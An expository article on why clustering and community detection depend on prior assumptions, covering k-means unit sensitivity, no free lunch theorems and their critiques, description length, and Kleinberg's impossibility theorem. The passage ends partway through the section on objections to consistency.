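# Why the prior determines the result when there is no training data: inductive bias in unsupervised learning and clustering

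## What a clustering method must assume before it sees the data

Clustering is the task of dividing a set of items into groups so that the items in a group resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Biologists use it to delimit species, physicians to classify diseases, and companies to segment their markets. The items can be points with coordinates, such as patients with two blood measurements each, or the nodes of a network, such as people linked by friendship. Grouping the nodes of a network using only the links between them is called community detection. Most clustering methods return a partition, which puts every item in exactly one group.

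Clustering is a form of unsupervised learning, which means it works without examples of correct answers. A supervised spam filter learns from messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, whereas a clustering program receives only the messages. Often nobody could supply the marks, because people disagree about what a group is. Hennig observes in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster, and that most papers proposing a new method never define the "true clusters" it should find. Hennig attributes this lack of agreement to the variety of purposes for which people use clustering. A biologist delimiting species, for instance, has to allow for species that spread over a wide area and vary a lot in size, so a method that heavily penalises large distances within a group is a poor choice for that job.

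### Four points and one change of units

The best-known clustering method, k-means, does penalise large distances within a group. The user supplies the points and the number of groups, k. Every possible partition into k groups then has a cost, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives as the within-cluster sum of squares:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c_i} \rVert^2$$

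Here $x_i$ is the position of point $i$, $c_i$ is its group, and $\mu_{c_i}$ is the mean position of that group. The best partition minimizes the objective.

Take four points at the corners of a rectangle 3 feet wide and 2 feet high, and ask for two groups. If the left-hand corners form one group and the right-hand corners the other, each point lies 1 foot from the mean of its group, and the cost is 4 × 1² = 4. If the top corners form one group and the bottom corners the other, each point lies 1.5 feet from its mean, and the cost is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Left/right wins. Now record the width in yards and leave the height in feet. Every horizontal distance shrinks by a factor of 3, left/right still costs 4, and top/bottom costs 4 × 0.5² = 1. The answer has flipped. These are the costs of all seven ways to split four points into two groups:

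| Split | Width in feet | Width in yards |
|---|---|---|
| Left / right | 4 | 4 |
| Top / bottom | 9 | 1 |
| One corner alone (four ways) | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Diagonally opposite corners together | 13 | 5 |

The result flips even though the points haven't moved, because the k-means cost treats one horizontal unit as equal to one vertical unit. Choosing the units therefore also sets how much width counts relative to height. Adding more points of the same kind doesn't remove the flip. With a hundred points at each corner, every cost in the table is a hundred times larger, so their order stays the same.

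The obvious fix is to standardise by dividing each variable by its own spread. This turns the rectangle into a square, and the two splits tie. But standardising also assumes that every variable should have equal influence. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), a companion to Hennig's work, gives a case where that assumption looks wrong. Respondents rate several questionnaire items from 1 to 10, and on some items nearly everyone answers between 4 and 7. The narrow range may well mean that people found those items uninteresting, in which case the small influence they have without standardising is about right. Deciding whether to standardise here requires knowledge of questionnaires that the data don't contain.

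"k-means" names both the cost and the usual procedure for lowering it, Lloyd's algorithm. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest group mean, recomputes the means, and repeats until nothing changes. It reaches a local optimum, which may not be the partition with the lowest cost. On the original rectangle, a run that starts from top/bottom stops there at once, at cost 9, because each corner is 1.5 feet from its own group's mean and 2.5 feet from the other. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, under its conditions, Lloyd's algorithm leaves nearly any starting partition unchanged when the data have very many coordinates, with very unbalanced partitions as a possible exception. The assumptions built into a clustering program therefore include its search procedure and starting point as well as its cost.

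### The empty training set

The general argument behind the example comes from network science. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) applies to community detection a framework that David Wolpert developed for supervised learning. The input $x$ is a network, and the output $y$ is the correct partition of its nodes. Some true relationship connects inputs to outputs, and the learner has to form a hypothesis $h$ about that relationship, expressed as a probability for each $y$ given each $x$.

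A supervised learner learns from a training set $d$ of $m$ pairs, each an input with its correct output. $P(h)$ is the probability of a hypothesis $h$ before the learner sees those pairs, and $P(h|d)$ is its probability afterward. With a large enough training set, $P(h)$ can start out close to uniform, because the examples will largely determine $P(h|d)$. Clustering and community detection have no such pairs, so $m = 0$ and $P(h|d)$ is just $P(h)$. The prediction then rests, as Peel and colleagues put it, "solely on the prior beliefs encoded in the model".

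That sentence is false if "data" includes the data set to be grouped. The program has all of this input $x$, whether it is four corners or a network of a million people. It lacks examples of other inputs with their correct groupings. In the rectangle case, a training example would be a second set of four corners, measured in the same units and labelled with top/bottom as the correct split. A 3-by-2 rectangle with that label would be enough to rule out the plain k-means objective in feet, which no number of unlabelled corners could do.

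Peel and colleagues use $h$ in two senses. They introduce it as a general relationship between networks and partitions, and a few paragraphs later use it for the prediction about one particular network, which they say depends on the network as well as on $P(h)$. McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019) restate the argument more clearly in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*. With no training data, all beliefs about how networks relate to partitions must be in the prior, and the method combines that prior with the observed network to produce its estimate. On this reading, the prior determines a rule, and the answer that rule gives depends on the input.

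The input can have a large effect on the result, because it determines which of the answers allowed by the method is returned, and a flexible method allows many. Some community detection methods can infer from the network whether links run mostly within groups or mostly between them, while more rigid methods assume one or the other. A larger network from the same source also carries more information and may give a more accurate partition, but according to Peel and colleagues, this works only if $P(h)$ is close enough to how the network arose. A supervised learner with a bad prior can recover as it gets more labelled examples, but an unsupervised learner has no labelled examples to correct its prior.

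McCarthy and colleagues note that designers of a few recent community detection methods train adjustable parameters on examples. For these methods $d$ is not empty, so the argument applies only to untrained methods, which are the majority.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Many clustering methods state their assumptions openly as probabilities, using Bayes' rule. Write $A$ for the observed network and $b$ for a candidate partition. Then

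$$P(b|A) = \frac{P(A|b)\,P(b)}{P(A)}$$

The prior $P(b)$ is the probability of the partition $b$ before we see the network $A$. The likelihood $P(A|b)$ is the probability that this network would arise if $b$ were the correct partition. The posterior $P(b|A)$ is the probability of the partition after we see the network. The denominator $P(A)$ is the same for every partition, so it does not affect which one has the highest posterior probability.

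A posterior over partitions is consistent with the claim that only the prior remains, because the two formulas condition on different things: $P(h|d)$ on labelled examples, $P(b|A)$ on the input. A clustering method must fix both the likelihood and $P(b)$ before seeing the network. Their product is the probability of a problem, meaning a data set paired with the partition that counts as correct for it. This is why Peel and colleagues can describe the assumptions of a community detection method as a prior over the kinds of problems its users expect to meet. "Prior" can therefore mean $P(b)$ alone or, more broadly, $P(b)$ together with the likelihood.

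Giving every partition the same prior probability still favours some numbers and sizes of groups over others. Four items have 15 possible partitions: one with a single group, seven with two groups, six with three, and one with every item on its own. A uniform prior therefore gives a probability of 14/15 that the items are divided into more than one group, before any evidence. With more items, the prior also favours a particular group size. *The Projection Method* (2023) explains that almost all groups in a randomly chosen partition of $n$ items have a size close to $\log n$, which is about 14 for a million items. Methods that maximise the likelihood and ignore the prior are equivalent to methods with a uniform prior, and they are biased towards groups of about that size.

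Inductive bias is whatever makes a method return one answer rather than another that fits the data equally well. Peixoto (2021), in *Inferring, explaining, and compressing*, defines it as the explicit or implicit assumptions that any learning algorithm must come with, and argues that users can choose which assumptions to make but must make some. The units in the rectangle example are an inductive bias, and so is the uniform prior.

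### Two ways to score a network partition

The most widely used probability model for community detection is the stochastic block model, in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. With two groups, the model has three numbers: the chance of a link inside the first group, inside the second, and between them. *Community detection in networks* (Fortunato and Hric, 2016) shows that different values of these numbers produce different structures. High chances inside groups and low chances between them produce communities in the everyday sense. The reverse produces groups whose members mostly link to outsiders, as buyers link to sellers. Another setting gives a dense core with a sparse periphery, and if all the chances are equal, the network has no groups. To detect communities with the model, a researcher looks for the partition that best accounts for the observed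 links.

Modularity, like the k-means cost, involves no explicit model of how the data arose. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected there if the network were rewired at random while each node kept, on average, its number of links. In a network of two triangles joined by a single link, six of the seven links lie inside a triangle, a share of 0.86. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so treating each triangle as a group gives a modularity of about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives zero. Since only links inside groups raise the score, maximising modularity can't pick out the buyers and sellers, while the stochastic block model can. *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection* (Peixoto and Kirkley, 2022) shows that every score for dividing a network into groups has an implicit model, under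 which maximising the score would be the best possible method.

### Counting the assumptions in bits

Converting probabilities into message lengths makes it easier to see what a prior does. An outcome with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits to transmit, so a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 takes 3. The description length of a network is the number of bits needed to send the partition and then the network, under a model that sender and receiver have agreed on.

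Suppose Bob wants to send Alice the two joined triangles. The six nodes make 15 pairs, each either linked or not. If Bob and Alice assume no groups and give each link a probability of 1/2, every pair takes 1 bit, so the message is 15 bits long. Suppose instead that they assume at most two groups, with a link probability of 7/8 inside a group and 1/8 between groups. Bob first sends the partition, using 1 bit for each of the other five nodes to say whether it is in the first node's group. This takes 5 bits, which corresponds to a prior probability of 1/32. He then sends the pairs. Fourteen of them have the more likely outcome and take 0.19 bits each, or 2.7 bits in total. The link that joins the triangles had a probability of only 1/8, so it takes 3 bits. The whole message is 5 + 2.7 + 3 = 10.7 bits, which is 4.3 bits shorter than the message without groups, so under these assumptions the triangles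 are worth reporting as groups.

Now suppose Bob and Alice agree on a different prior, which gives this partition a probability of 1/1,024. Sending the partition then takes 10 bits, the total rises to 15.7 bits, and the message without groups is shorter, even though the network and the likelihood haven't changed. The description length is $-\log_2$ of the product of the likelihood and the prior, so the partition with the shortest message under a given model always has the highest posterior probability. A researcher who compresses a network therefore relies on a prior just as much as one who explicitly applies Bayes' rule.

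### Measuring how well two partitions agree

Researchers often test a clustering method by generating artificial data from a known partition and measuring how closely the method's partition matches it. One measure is mutual information, the number of bits that an item's group in one partition provides about its group in the other. Researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1 (normalized mutual information) or correct it for chance agreement (adjusted mutual information). Another measure is the Rand index, the share of item pairs that are together in both partitions or apart in both. The adjusted Rand index corrects this share for chance, so that identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

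Knowing whether a corner of the rectangle is on the left or right reveals nothing about whether it is at the top or bottom, so the mutual information between the left/right and top/bottom splits is 0 bits. The two splits agree on two of the six pairs of corners, the diagonal ones, which both splits separate. After correction for chance, the mutual information and pair-agreement scores are both −0.5, which is lower than random groupings score on average.

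Different scores don't always rank methods the same way. Fortunato and Hric compared two community detection programs, Ganxis and LinkCommunities, on the same artificial networks. Ganxis did clearly better on a version of normalized mutual information. On the Omega index, which extends the adjusted Rand index to overlapping groups, its lead was smaller, and LinkCommunities did better once more than about half of each node's links led outside its own group.

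## Proofs that no method is best over all problems

A clustering method has to assume a prior, and the no free lunch theorems prove that no prior is better than all the others if every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, for supervised learning, in 1996. Most of the later argument is about the condition that every problem counts equally.

### Wolpert's theorem for supervised learning

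Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict the other two. Four answers are still possible, since both kinds may be tasty, neither may be, or only the first or only the second may be. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both kinds right under one of these answers, one kind right under two, and neither right under the last. If the four answers count equally, every learner gets half of its predictions right on average, including one that finds a pattern in the first six kinds and predicts the opposite.

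The general proof also works by counting. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ labelled examples. There are $k^{n-m}$ functions that fit the examples. For any input outside the training set, $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions give each possible output. A learner that initially assigns equal probability to every function therefore gives each possible output for that input a probability of $1/k$, however many examples it has seen.

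This qualifies a suggestion by Peel and colleagues that a supervised learner could start from a uniform prior and rely on a large training set. That works if the prior is uniform over a restricted set of functions, such as straight lines. If it is uniform over all functions, the learner can infer nothing about new inputs from the training set. So supervised learners need a prior too, and they use labelled examples only to select among the possibilities it allows.

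Wolpert's own version also covers noisy relationships between inputs and outputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that it averages uniformly only over how the inputs are labelled. The inputs can follow any distribution.

### One network has more than one possible true partition

Peel and colleagues extended the theorem to community detection and to clustering in general. They also proved that a network never determines the partition that produced it.

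Any network of $N$ nodes can be produced by two processes with different true partitions. In the first, all the nodes belong to one group and every pair has the same probability $p$ of a link, strictly between 0 and 1. This is the Erdős–Rényi random graph model, which can produce every network on those nodes. In the second, each node is alone in its own group, and the process fixes the exact number of links between each pair of groups. Each of those numbers is 0 or 1, so together they list the network's links, and the process produces that network with certainty.

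The two joined triangles have 15 pairs of nodes. With $p = 1/2$, the random graph model produces this network with probability 1/32,768, while the exact counts produce it with probability 1. The exact counts are no better an explanation, because someone had to choose them from 32,768 possible lists. Both descriptions take 15 bits, the first for the links and the second for the counts. The message that names the two triangles first takes 10.7 bits, but it is shorter only because Bob and Alice had agreed on a suitable prior.

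Peel and colleagues concede that the two processes in their proof are of little practical interest. They offer the karate club network as a realistic case, since two plausible models could have produced it from very different partitions. They also write that any partition may "plausibly" have generated a given network, but they prove only that every partition is possible, because a process that ignores the partition can produce any network from any partition. How probable each partition is depends on how probable the processes are, which can't be determined from the network alone.

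### The sum over all problems

The no free lunch theorem for community detection adds up a method's errors over every generating process $g$ and every true partition $T$:

$$\sum_{g,\,T} \ell\big(T, f(g(T))\big) = \Lambda(\ell)$$

Here $g(T)$ is the network that the process produces from the true partition $T$, $f$ is the method, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the method's answer is from $T$. The total $\Lambda(\ell)$ depends on the loss but is the same for every method. Peel and colleagues prove this by treating community detection as supervised learning with an empty training set and applying Wolpert's theorem.

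A more direct proof uses the formulation in *No free lunch in community detection?* (Peixoto, 2021), where a problem is a network $A$ paired with a correct partition $b$, and every pair counts once. For a fixed network, the method returns one answer, while the correct partition ranges over all the possibilities. If the loss summed over those possibilities is the same for every answer, then every method has the same total loss on that network. This holds for each network, so every method also has the same total loss over all problems.

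Six nodes have 203 partitions, so the joined triangles appear in 203 problems, each with a different correct partition. If the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise, a method that returns the two triangles is right in one of these problems and wrong in 202. The same is true of a method that puts all six nodes in one group and of a method that groups the nodes alphabetically by name.

This count also shows that a method's gains and losses balance within each network. A method that returns the triangles does worse on problems with the same network but a different correct answer, such as one that pairs each node with a node from the other triangle. A method could therefore return the most sensible partition of every type of network and still have the same total as the rest. A 2017 announcement from the Santa Fe Institute was wrong to say that the theorem means an algorithm that is exceptionally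 good on one type of network must be exceptionally bad on another.

### Why the score must favour no answer

The proof only works for a loss under which every answer has the same total over all possible correct answers, and some popular scores don't meet this condition. Peel and colleagues give an example with three nodes, which can be partitioned in five ways. The table gives the normalized mutual information between each pair of partitions. Each row is a method that ignores the network and always returns the same partition, and each column is a possible correct answer.

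| Answer always given | 123 | 12 / 3 | 13 / 2 | 23 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 (one group) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 12 / 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 13 / 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 23 / 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 1 / 2 / 3 (all separate) | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.66 |

A method that doesn't use the data averages 0.66 if it always separates the nodes and 0.20 if it always puts them together. Peel and colleagues compare this to guessing the position of a random point in a circle, where the centre is the best guess because it is closer on average to the other points than any point on the edge.

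Putting every node in its own group scores well because the group then identifies the node, which determines the node's group in any other partition. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, show that mutual information, before normalization, gives this partition the highest possible score whatever the true partition is. The bias also affects ordinary comparisons of methods. When they ran popular algorithms on many artificial networks, the choice of measure changed which algorithms looked best, and the traditional measures favoured those that found too many groups.

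Peel and colleagues therefore use adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the score expected by chance among partitions with the same group sizes. In the three-node case, the three middle answers then average 0, but the two extreme answers average 0.20, because each scores 1 when it is correct and 0 otherwise. The average for the extreme answers is always one divided by the number of partitions, so with ten nodes it is only 1/115,975.

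McCarthy and colleagues try to remove this leftover, which they call a "free morsel". They argue that a method can return any partition, so the chance correction should average over all partitions, not only those with the same group sizes. They hold the true partition $T$ fixed and subtract the mutual information between $T$ and an answer, averaged over all possible answers. For each $T$, the corrected scores of all the answers then add up to zero, so they conclude that the theorem holds exactly.

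However, their proof sums over the wrong variable. The theorem requires every answer to have the same total score over all true partitions, but they show that every true partition has the same total score over all answers. The two would be equivalent if their score were symmetric, but it isn't. With three nodes, and with the maximum in their formula set to $\log N$ as in their proof, always separating the nodes scores an average of 0.44 over all true partitions, and always putting them together scores −0.49.

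The theorem becomes exact if we take each answer's mutual information with the true partition, subtract that answer's average over all possible true partitions, and don't rescale the result. Each answer's scores then add up to zero. The theorem is also exact if the score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 otherwise, since each of the five fixed answers then averages 1/5.

### The uniform average is itself a prior

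Peixoto accepts the theorem and objects to the lesson that people take from it. Giving every problem equal weight is the same as drawing problems at random from the distribution

$$P(A,b) = P(A)\,P(b), \qquad P(A) = 2^{-N(N-1)/2}$$

with every partition equally probable. Under this distribution, the network and its correct partition are independent, so neither carries any information about the other. The uniform average looks like a way to avoid assumptions, but it assumes that there is nothing to find.

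A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs. Under the uniform distribution, each pair is linked with probability 1/2, so the network takes 4,950 bits to transmit, and knowing the correct partition doesn't save any. By contrast, under the link probabilities that Bob and Alice agreed on, the links in the joined triangles take 5.7 bits instead of 15 once Alice knows the partition. Peixoto calls a community structure learnable if knowing the partition shortens the description of the network.

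Almost no uniformly drawn network can be compressed by much, whichever model one uses, because there are far fewer short messages than networks. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all strings of a given length can be compressed by $k$ bits or more. Fewer than one network in 500 trillion can therefore be compressed by 50 bits or more.

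Peixoto concludes that "all algorithms perform equally poorly" would be a better summary of the theorem than "equally well". When problems are drawn uniformly, guessing a partition without looking at the network does as well as any other method. If the network and partition are related, some methods can use the relationship better than others, and the posterior $P(b|A)$ gives the best method. Even then, the relationship may be too weak for any method to detect.

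### Combining many models costs few bits

Different relationships between network and partition have different best methods, so a user still seems to have to choose. Peixoto's answer is to combine the candidates. Suppose there are $M$ models, and give each a prior probability of $1/M$:

$$P(A,b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(A,b\,|\,\mathcal{H}_i)$$

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides shows that the combined model needs at most $\log_2 M$ more bits than the best model for this network, or at most 10 more bits with 1,000 models. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the same bound for sequence prediction when the models have unequal weights. The extra loss relative to model $i$ is then at most $-\log w(i)$, where $w(i)$ is that model's weight.

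Ten extra bits are negligible when a network takes thousands to describe, but they could almost double the message for the joined triangles. The bound also applies only to models on the list. If all 1,000 models describe a network badly, the combination will too. The bound is on the length of the message, so it doesn't directly limit how far the resulting partition is from the correct one.

### What "correct" has to mean for the objection to work

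Peixoto adds that the uniform assumption is easy to refute for real data, since almost any observed network can be compressed or fails a statistical test of randomness. But this doesn't undermine the direct proof above, which works one network at a time and so holds whatever weight each network gets, even if all the networks are highly structured. The proof only requires that, for each network, every partition is equally likely to be the correct one.

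If a network can be compressed, its links have a pattern. To conclude that the theorem doesn't apply, one also has to assume that the correct partition is related to that pattern. Peixoto makes this assumption explicitly, arguing that few people would call an arbitrary pairing of a network with a partition a community detection problem. If "correct" means "helped to produce the links", the assumption is true by definition and the objection succeeds.

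Not every use of clustering fits that definition. *Descriptive vs. Inferential Community Detection in Networks* (Peixoto, 2023) gives the example of chip design, where engineers divide a circuit into parts with few connections between them and don't need to know how the circuit's network arose. The right division still depends on the links, so the uniform average is wrong here too. But the shortest description may not give the right division. If the links are random, the shortest description has a single group, but the engineers still have to divide the circuit.

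### Dropping the uniform average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that the uniform average is unjustified, and replace the theorem with a weaker claim that doesn't need that average: for every learning algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does well. This holds for clustering because, on any network, the correct partition could be one that the method doesn't return. The method then fails, while a method that always returns that partition succeeds.

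This is nearly trivial, but it is enough to show that every method has an inductive bias. It doesn't make all methods equal, because one method could still do better than another on nearly every problem anyone will meet and worse on a few. Peixoto makes a similar point with the saying that a broken clock is right twice a day.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution, and describes it as a tool for proving other things. Wolpert puts more weight on a formula for expected performance. In the notation used here, with $s$ for the score, it amounts to

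$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{A,\,b} P(A,b)\; s\big(b, f(A)\big)$$

A method's overall performance depends on two factors. One describes the problems that occur, and the other describes how well the method does on each. The method does well overall to the extent that the two are aligned. Peixoto would agree, and concludes that users should state their inductive bias openly.

They differ over what follows when the distribution over problems isn't uniform. Wolpert argues that non-uniformity alone is no reason to prefer any particular method, because the distribution could favour a rival. Averaged over all possible distributions, every method again performs equally well. One of Wolpert's examples compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a researcher hides part of the labelled data and picks the algorithm that best predicts the hidden part, while in anti-cross-validation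 the researcher picks the one that predicts it worst. Without an assumption about which problems occur, the theorems give no reason to prefer cross-validation. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, but notes that nobody has formalized the assumption behind this preference.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over all distributions repeats the uniform assumption, this time about the distributions themselves. They think critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof and try to show that the world is regular, because Wolpert should have had to justify the uniform average. They also question whether it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to learning situations.

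Their own solution is to justify an algorithm relative to a model rather than for all problems. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model as inputs, and the user is responsible for the model. Bayesian inference, for example, can't produce an output without a prior. One can then prove that the algorithm does well relative to the model it was given, which is a reason to prefer it to an algorithm that picks the least probable answer under the same model.

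In clustering, this favours methods with an explicit model. If the assumed stochastic block model and prior are right, a method that returns the most probable partition is at least as likely as any other to return the correct one. But this guarantee doesn't help with choosing the model, and cross-validation against correct partitions is impossible when none are known.

### Simplicity as a shared bias

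Goldblum and colleagues go furthest in dismissing the theorems, which they write "should play no part" in discussions of inductive bias. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. They first prove their own no free lunch theorem, which states that if the labels of a large data set are random, with high probability no classifier with a short description does appreciably better than guessing. They then argue that real labels are far from random and that neural networks already favour simple patterns, so one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle very different problems.

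In one experiment, they trained neural networks to predict the labels of several tabular data sets and two image collections, then used the trained networks to compress the labels. For most of the tabular sets and both image collections, the compressed labels and the description of the network together took far fewer bits than random labels would. In another experiment, they rearranged tabular data, such as records of advertising clicks and flight delays, into images. A small network of a type designed for photographs still predicted the labels well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They also found that language models with random, untrained parameters generate simple repeating sequences more often than complicated ones.

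The experiments with labels test the assumption that matters for the theorem, because they measure whether the correct answers are related to the inputs and not only whether the inputs have structure. These experiments require known correct answers. The calculation that a researcher could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 labelled validation examples, and expect the validation error to be within 3.4 percentage points of the error on new data, also requires them, so a researcher with one unlabelled network can't use either approach. The data sets are also a selected group, since people tend to collect labels when they expect the inputs to predict them.

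A textbook form of the no free lunch theorem relies on uniformly distributed inputs as its worst case. That case can't occur if the distribution is known to have low Rényi entropy, which means it spreads its probability unevenly. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) derives a modified theorem for the remaining cases. This way around the original theorem also requires knowing something about the source of the data in advance.

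### Which description language?

Peixoto relies on short descriptions, as do Goldblum and colleagues, but the length of a description depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity. Given a prior $\nu$, one can design a code that describes each outcome $x$ in $\log_2 1/\nu(x)$ bits, rounded up, so that the outcomes the prior favours have the shortest descriptions. In Bob and Alice's example, a different code for partitions likewise made the description of the two triangles too long for them to be reported.

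This doesn't justify the uniform average, because almost all networks are still incompressible in any language fixed in advance. But the language determines which few networks are compressible and which partition gives the shortest description. Occam's razor favors the shortest description but doesn't determine which language to use.

Ray Solomonoff tried to settle it in 1964 by extending the mixture of $M$ models to a mixture of all computer programs, a method now called Solomonoff induction. Infinitely many programs can't have equal weights that add up to 1, so shorter programs get larger weights. By the mixture bound, the predictions are then nearly as good as those of any computable method, with a maximum gap that depends on the length of that method's program. Peixoto cites this as a rigorous basis for using compression to choose between models, but notes that no algorithm can carry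 it out.

Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain why the limitation is hard to avoid. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence that the method never learns by always choosing a next digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A simple program can generate this sequence, so another computable method predicts it perfectly. Therefore, no computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. Sterkenburg adds that considering only computable sources is already an inductive assumption, though a very broad one.

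The choice of programming language also remains a problem. Ebtekar and colleagues note that for data of any fixed length, one can choose the language so that Solomonoff's prior takes any shape. The effect of the language eventually fades with an endless sequence, but a clustering method usually gets one data set of a fixed size.

They propose measuring a program's length relative to all the information already available to the person making the prediction. A program that uses a known database or an established method is then short. They prove that another predictor can do better than this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This makes simplicity relative to what the user knows instead of absolute, which is close to what Hennig asks of someone choosing a clustering method for a particular purpose.

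Past experience alone can't supply the starting point. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by applying the counting argument to whole problems instead of single inputs. Suppose researchers had the correct partitions of a thousand networks and used them to choose a method. If every possible sequence of problems is equally probable, those partitions give no information about the next network. They are useful only if the next problem resembles the earlier ones, which is another assumption. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the point to any formal procedure for deciding whether a model is adequate, since the procedure has its own assumptions. It also maintains that some models are demonstrably better than others for some problems.

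In clustering, even an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff induction cannot determine which partition is correct, because it learns by comparing its predictions with what it observes next, and it never observes a correct partition. Two programs can give the same probability to every network but attach different partitions to it, one reporting the two triangles and the other a single group of six. Both predict the links equally well, so their relative weights, and hence the preference between the partitions, stay as the prior set them however many more networks are observed.

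## Proofs that reasonable demands on clustering conflict

The no free lunch theorems are about how close a method comes to the correct partition. Other proofs are about whether one method can satisfy a set of demands that any sensible method would seem to meet, without reference to a correct partition. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can meet three such demands at once.

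### Three demands

The method receives a distance $d$ for every pair of points and returns a partition $f(d)$. It must also determine the number of groups. Suppose A and B are 1 metre apart, C is 4 metres from both, and the method returns AB / C, with C on its own.

*Scale invariance* means that multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the answer unchanged, so $f(\alpha d) = f(d)$. In centimetres the distances are 100, 400 and 400, and the answer must still be AB / C. (The rectangle example changed the units of width only, so this demand doesn't rule out that flip.)

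*Richness* means that the method can return every possible partition of the points, given a suitable set of distances. Three points have five partitions. A method that always returns two groups can return only three of the five, so it is not rich.

*Consistency* means that the method still returns the same groups after distances change, provided no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks. If A and B move to half a metre apart and C moves to 5 metres from both, the method must still return AB / C.

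### The proof

One partition refines another if it only divides the other's groups further, as AB / C / D refines AB / CD. Kleinberg showed that a scale-invariant, consistent method can never return both a partition and a refinement of it, but richness requires it to return both.

Suppose a method returns AB / CD when A–B and C–D are 2 apart and all other pairs are 3 apart. By consistency, it also returns AB / CD whenever those two distances are at most 2 and the others are at least 3. Suppose it also returns AB / C / D when A–B is 1 and all other pairs are 4 apart. By consistency, it does so whenever A–B is at most 1 and the others are at least 4. Now consider a third set of distances, and the same set doubled:

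| | A–B | C–D | Other pairs | Answer that consistency requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third set | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | AB / CD |
| Doubled | 1 | 4 | 6 | AB / C / D |

Scale invariance requires the two answers to match, so no such method exists. The same construction works for other starting distances with a different multiplier.

Every partition refines the one that puts all points in a single group. So if a scale-invariant and consistent method ever returns a single group, it must do so for all data, which means it can't find groups in some data sets and no groups in others.

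Kleinberg also proved a converse, which the notes *Kleinberg’s Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* explain. For any collection of partitions in which none refines another, there is a scale-invariant and consistent method that can return exactly those partitions. With four points, the largest such collection has seven of the 15 partitions, for example all those with two groups. The designer has to choose the collection before applying the method to any distances, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

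### Three ways to stop single linkage

Single linkage, a familiar clustering method, can meet any two of the demands at once. It starts with every point alone and links pairs of points, closest first. Points joined by a chain of links form a group. Without a stopping rule, all the points end up in one group.

| Stop when | Demands met | Demand given up |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ groups remain | Scale invariance, consistency | Richness |
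| The next link is longer than $r$ | Richness, consistency | Scale invariance |
| The next link is longer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest distance | Scale invariance, richness | Consistency |

Each rule fails on three points at the corners of a triangle with 1-metre sides. With $k = 2$, the method has to group two of the points, although no pair is closer than any other. With $r = 0.5$, it leaves all three separate if the distances are in metres but joins them if the distances are in kilometres, because each distance is then 0.001.

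With $\alpha = 1/2$, the method again leaves all three points separate, because every side is longer than half the largest distance. If we move A and C until they are 2 metres apart, with B halfway between them, every distance grows or stays the same, so consistency requires the points to stay separate. But A–B and B–C are now exactly half the largest distance, so the method puts all three in one group.

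Choosing a stopping rule therefore means choosing which demand to give up, and each rule also requires a number that the distances don't supply. Single linkage meets all three demands if the user supplies the number of groups, $k$, because richness then need only cover partitions into $k$ groups. *Towards Theoretical Foundations of Clustering* (Ackerman, 2012) uses this to argue that the impossibility comes from Kleinberg's formalism and not from clustering itself.

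### Doubts about consistency

Most objections are to consistency, which k-means violates even when $k$ is fixed. Suppose that, in a space with enough dimensions, a hundred points are all 2 units from one another and a lone point is 3 units from each of them. With $k = 2$, k-means separates the lone point from the hundred. Now suppose fifty of the hundred move almost to one spot and the other fifty almost to another, with the spots 2 units apart and each 3 units from the lone point. No distance within the hundred has grown and no distance to the lone point has changed, so consistency requires the same clusters. But k-means now separates the two groups of fifty and puts the lone point with one of them.

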